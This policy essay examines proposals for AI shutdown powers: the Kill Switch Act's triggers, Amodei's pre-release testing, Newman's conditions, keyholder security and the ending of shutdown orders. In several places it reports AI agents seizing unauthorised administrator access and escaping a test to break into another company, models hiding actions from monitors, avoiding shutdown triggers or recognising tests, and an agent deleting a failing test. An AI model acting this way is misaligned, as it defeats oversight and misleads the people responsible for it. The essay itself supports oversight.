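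In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether the triggers come too late

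To order a shutdown under the bill, the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter of the bill, described it more broadly, as empowering the government to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses "credible risk" only in a passage about the measures that companies might have to be capable of taking.

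Waiting for the damage threshold could be very expensive. Suppose a faulty agent does $1 million of damage on its first day, and the daily damage doubles after that. The total passes $100 million on the seventh day, when it reaches $127 million. If officials need two more days to confirm the figure and get the agent stopped, the total reaches $511 million. An order at the end of the third day, on good evidence that the damage was doubling, would have limited the total to $7 million.

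The other three triggers can come well before ten deaths, because a system that hides its actions from a monitor may not have harmed anyone yet. But officials first have to learn of the concealment, and the company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for about eleven and a half days when the company's monitoring raised an alert. If the company had then taken the full 15 days to report it, the department might have learned of the problem nearly four weeks after it began.

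The July incident may not have counted under the bill. Broadband Breakfast notes that it began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, as happening in a controlled environment. The department could therefore argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached the open internet, while OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it still applied. It would be better to settle that question before agents are breaking into another company.

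The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the June order against Anthropic either, although its sponsors cite that case as a reason for passing it. Officials objected to what people might do with Fable, and nobody had shown that the model had caused large losses, hidden anything or escaped control.

The simplest fix would be to adopt South Korea's trigger. Perez proposes an emergency power to avert "serious, imminent harm", which would also cover the cloud companies and hosting services that run agents. Officials would then have to judge a danger before it had fully appeared and would make more mistakes, so such a power needs tighter time limits on orders.

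### Amodei's proposals to act before release

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to act earlier still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared advanced models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before carrying passengers. Under his proposal, outside experts would test every model above a certain amount of computing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

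The later essays moved from releases to development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

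Like OpenAI's pauses, a block on a training run should be easier to sustain than the withdrawal of a product, because no customers depend on an unfinished model. But evidence would be a problem, because officials would have to judge the model before it was finished, using information that mostly belongs to its developer. Anthropic rolled back some training of one model in February 2026 and froze part of its training in April, but Perez notes that it disclosed neither delay until August. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the November essay revealed another training delay. If outsiders learn about such decisions months later, they can't tell when a company should have stopped and didn't.

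Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's and the right to publish. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Perez objects that these arrangements rest on contracts rather than law, so a company could presumably end them when they became inconvenient. Amodei would require them by law, which would resolve most of that objection. The fixed wait needs less evidence, because it applies whether or not anyone has found a fault. But if investigating a suspicious result takes six months, a 90-day wait will end before anyone has an answer.

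### Newman's conditions

Newman thinks "we can always shut it down" is almost guaranteed to fail as a safety plan without certain preparations, and is extremely questionable even with them. In Newman's view, an independent group, probably a government body, should decide when to shut a system down, using unambiguous criteria. Newman also thinks that operators should build a switch that works everywhere and rehearse using it, that no critical service should rely on advanced AI, and that the economy shouldn't depend on a single AI design.

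Newman models the independent group on the range safety officer, who decides whether to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. The officer's job is to protect people on the ground, not to get the rocket into orbit. A cabinet secretary is a poor substitute because the president can dismiss the secretary, and the administration may be promoting the AI industry or quarrelling with one company in it. An agency whose head serves a fixed term would come closer to what Newman wants.

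Independent people still need to know what is happening, as a range safety officer does by tracking the rocket without asking the company that built it. Perez would give outside evaluators a legal right to inspect models and contest a developer's findings. The EU's scientific panel can already raise an alert about a general-purpose model, but only the Commission can compel the developer to give access. Staff can also provide information, and California and Connecticut now bar leading developers from punishing safety employees who report a catastrophic danger, although a report is of limited use if the official who receives it can't order a stop.

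Rehearsal is probably the easiest of Newman's conditions to meet. Suppose a shutdown needs action at all six places in the table above, and each action works 95 per cent of the time. If the failures are unrelated, the whole shutdown works about 74 per cent of the time. If practice raises each figure to 99 per cent, it works about 94 per cent of the time. Drills would also turn up forgotten copies, like the one OpenAI found on 29 July. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to have a shutdown capability, but not to practise using it. Companies would have to keep drill records away from the models, since a model that could read them would learn the procedure.

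Keeping advanced AI out of critical services is the least realistic condition, because hospitals and power companies will want to use whatever works best. Perez suggests a weaker duty that seems more achievable. Each essential service would have to maintain a minimum capacity without the AI system, such as enough staff and equipment to triage patients, authorise payments or keep the water running. The Kill Switch Act would have the department consider requiring backups, including earlier versions of the same system, which are convenient but may have the same fault.

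### Criteria agreed before the emergency

A reader told Newman that a shutdown needs an actual reason, and fixed criteria could also provide one. A board that discovers an urgent danger has no time to persuade staff, customers and investors. But if everyone has already accepted a rule, the board only has to show that the system has broken it.

A company could require staff to stop any test in which an agent gains administrator access that nobody gave it, and not to resume until somebody outside the test team has explained how it happened. About two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, agents in OpenAI's test gained such access. An alert followed the next day, but on-call staff let the test continue. Under this rule, the staff would only have had to check who had administrator access, rather than estimate how dangerous the agents were. Anyone who disputed the stop could have checked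 the same records.

This kind of reason is clear and legitimate, especially because people with authority adopted the rule before they knew whose work it would interrupt. Staff who object can argue that the rule is bad, but they can't easily claim that somebody invented it to target them. OpenAI's directors had no such rule in 2023, and had to defend a general complaint about candour after acting on it.

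Agreeing beforehand also lets people decide calmly how many false alarms they will tolerate. Suppose one test in 1,000 is dangerous (in practice, this figure would have to be a guess), and that agents gain unauthorised access in 90 per cent of the dangerous tests and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. If staff stopped every test in which an agent gained such access, about 98 per cent of the stops would be false alarms, but the rule could still be worthwhile. Staff who understood this in advance would be less likely to treat repeated false alarms as proof that the rule was foolish.

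A shutdown rule loses much of its value if officials may ignore it. The Kill Switch Act allows but does not require the secretary to order a shutdown after ten deaths. If ten deaths had automatically grounded an aircraft model, the Boeing 737 MAX would have stopped flying after its first crash instead of four and a half months later. But such a rule would also ground many sound aircraft. One compromise is to require a short shutdown and let officials decide whether to extend it.

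### Hijacking and political abuse

A switch that can stop every copy of a widely used model would attract criminals and hostile governments, because an attacker who learned to send a valid order could shut down thousands of businesses at once. Perez argues that the means of checking and carrying out an order should be independent of the agent, so that the agent can neither judge whether the order binds it nor disable the switch.

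Requiring more than one person to approve an order would help too. Suppose each keyholder has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable in time, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of stealing any one key. With a single keyholder, the operator can stop the system 90 per cent of the time. With three keyholders, any two of whom can act together, that rises to about 97 per cent, and the attacker's chance of success falls from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. The gain depends on the keys being separate. If all three are on the same company network, one break-in could expose them all.

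Authentication doesn't help if the authorised official abuses the switch. A government could threaten to shut down a company that criticised it, or use a shutdown to favour a rival. Amodei would limit the power to the four named risks and add safeguards against political favouritism. But almost any strong model poses some risk of cyberattacks, so a hostile official could probably find a pretext. A better protection is to give every company's model the same published test, so that anyone can see if one model is shut down while a rival with the same score stays on.

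The Kill Switch Act offers some protection, because a court could compare an order with the four triggers. But the fourth trigger is so broad that it arguably covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program, since the agent is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. The bill also sets no deadline for the court's decision, so a company might lose most of its customers before winning its case.

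A government without a limited power to order shutdowns may still stop a system by other means. In June 2026 officials stopped Fable by private letter, without any law designed for the purpose. A statute with narrow triggers, published reasons and quick review would restrain a government better.

### Criteria that miss the danger

Companies can organize their activities so that a fixed rule doesn't apply to them. For example, a developer could describe an early release to selected customers as structured testing. A capable AI system might also learn which actions trigger a stop and avoid them. Perez warns that recorded incidents could then fall because the danger had become harder to see.

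Some dangers build up without any single step breaking a rule. Perez describes an ordinary assistant that drifts beyond its task through a series of small, reasonable-looking actions. Dhodapkar and Pishori, whose study Perez cites, built a monitor for such patterns that detected about 95 per cent of violations, with nearly four steps of warning on average. A shutdown criterion could therefore cover patterns of behaviour as well as single acts, though outsiders would find patterns harder to check.

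New kinds of danger are a more serious problem. Amodei opposed detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and such rules might have created paperwork while missing the important risks. The Kill Switch Act would have the department update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but not the definition of a covered incident. Congress would have to amend the law to add a new trigger.

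Meeting fixed criteria should therefore be enough to justify a stop, but it should not be required. Officials could keep the power to order a stop of perhaps three days for a danger the criteria don't cover, provided that they published their reasons before the stop ended. If publishing them would be dangerous, officials could show the evidence to a court instead. Officials could abuse this power, but a three-day shutdown does less harm than an indefinite one.

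### Models in other countries

An American order can't stop a model that a Chinese company runs in China. It also does little to stop a model whose weights have been published. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that run a system and offer it as a service, so it probably wouldn't cover a developer that only published a model's weights, or most people who downloaded them.

How much it helps to shut down one model depends on the danger. If a company's agent is diverting electricity or breaking into other people's computers, stopping it helps even if every other model keeps running. If the danger is that criminals can use a certain ability, and foreign models have it too, a shutdown at home mostly sends the criminals to those models and may also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Officials should have to compare the model with the alternatives before they order a shutdown to prevent that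 kind of misuse.

When the same danger exists in several countries, governments have to cooperate. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and the November essay welcomes American steps towards a US-China hotline for reporting incidents. One government could use the hotline to tell the other what to look for, but the other would still decide whether to act.

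Antivirus companies, internet providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together voluntarily to contain the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in November 2008. Perez quotes one participant as saying the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Voluntary cooperation was workable because almost nobody wanted the worm to spread. Countries would find it much harder to agree to stop a model that earned one of them billions of dollars.

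### Ending a shutdown

Perez proposes that every emergency order expire after a short period unless officials renew it on fresh evidence. The order would have to state its reasons, the conditions for resuming, and who may certify that the operator has met them. The US Clean Air Act is a partial precedent. It lets the regulator issue its own order in an emergency, but the order lasts no more than 60 days.

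An expiry date on a shutdown order protects companies from an official who shuts a system down and then loses interest. It also gives people who want the system back a chance to block each renewal. If a danger lasted 26 weeks and each order lasted two weeks, officials would have to renew the order 12 times. If each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of going through, the shutdown would have only about a 28 per cent chance of lasting as long as the danger.

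The burden of proof should shift from officials to the operator as the evidence improves. An order based on suspicion should lapse unless officials can support it. Once an independent investigation has confirmed a serious fault, the system should stay off until its operator shows that the fault is gone. The operator shouldn't certify its own repair, because it wants the revenue from restarting. The official who gave the order shouldn't decide alone whether to lift it, because lifting it may look like admitting a mistake.

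Good restoration conditions are ones that other people can test. Engineers could check that Boeing's new 737 MAX software compared two sensors. A model that officials suspect of deception is harder to test, since it may pass because it recognises the test. In that case, the conditions should cover what the model is able to do as well as how it behaves. The operator might have to remove its administrator access, put its records where it can't change them, and let an outside team monitor it. Inspectors could confirm each of these steps without trusting the model.
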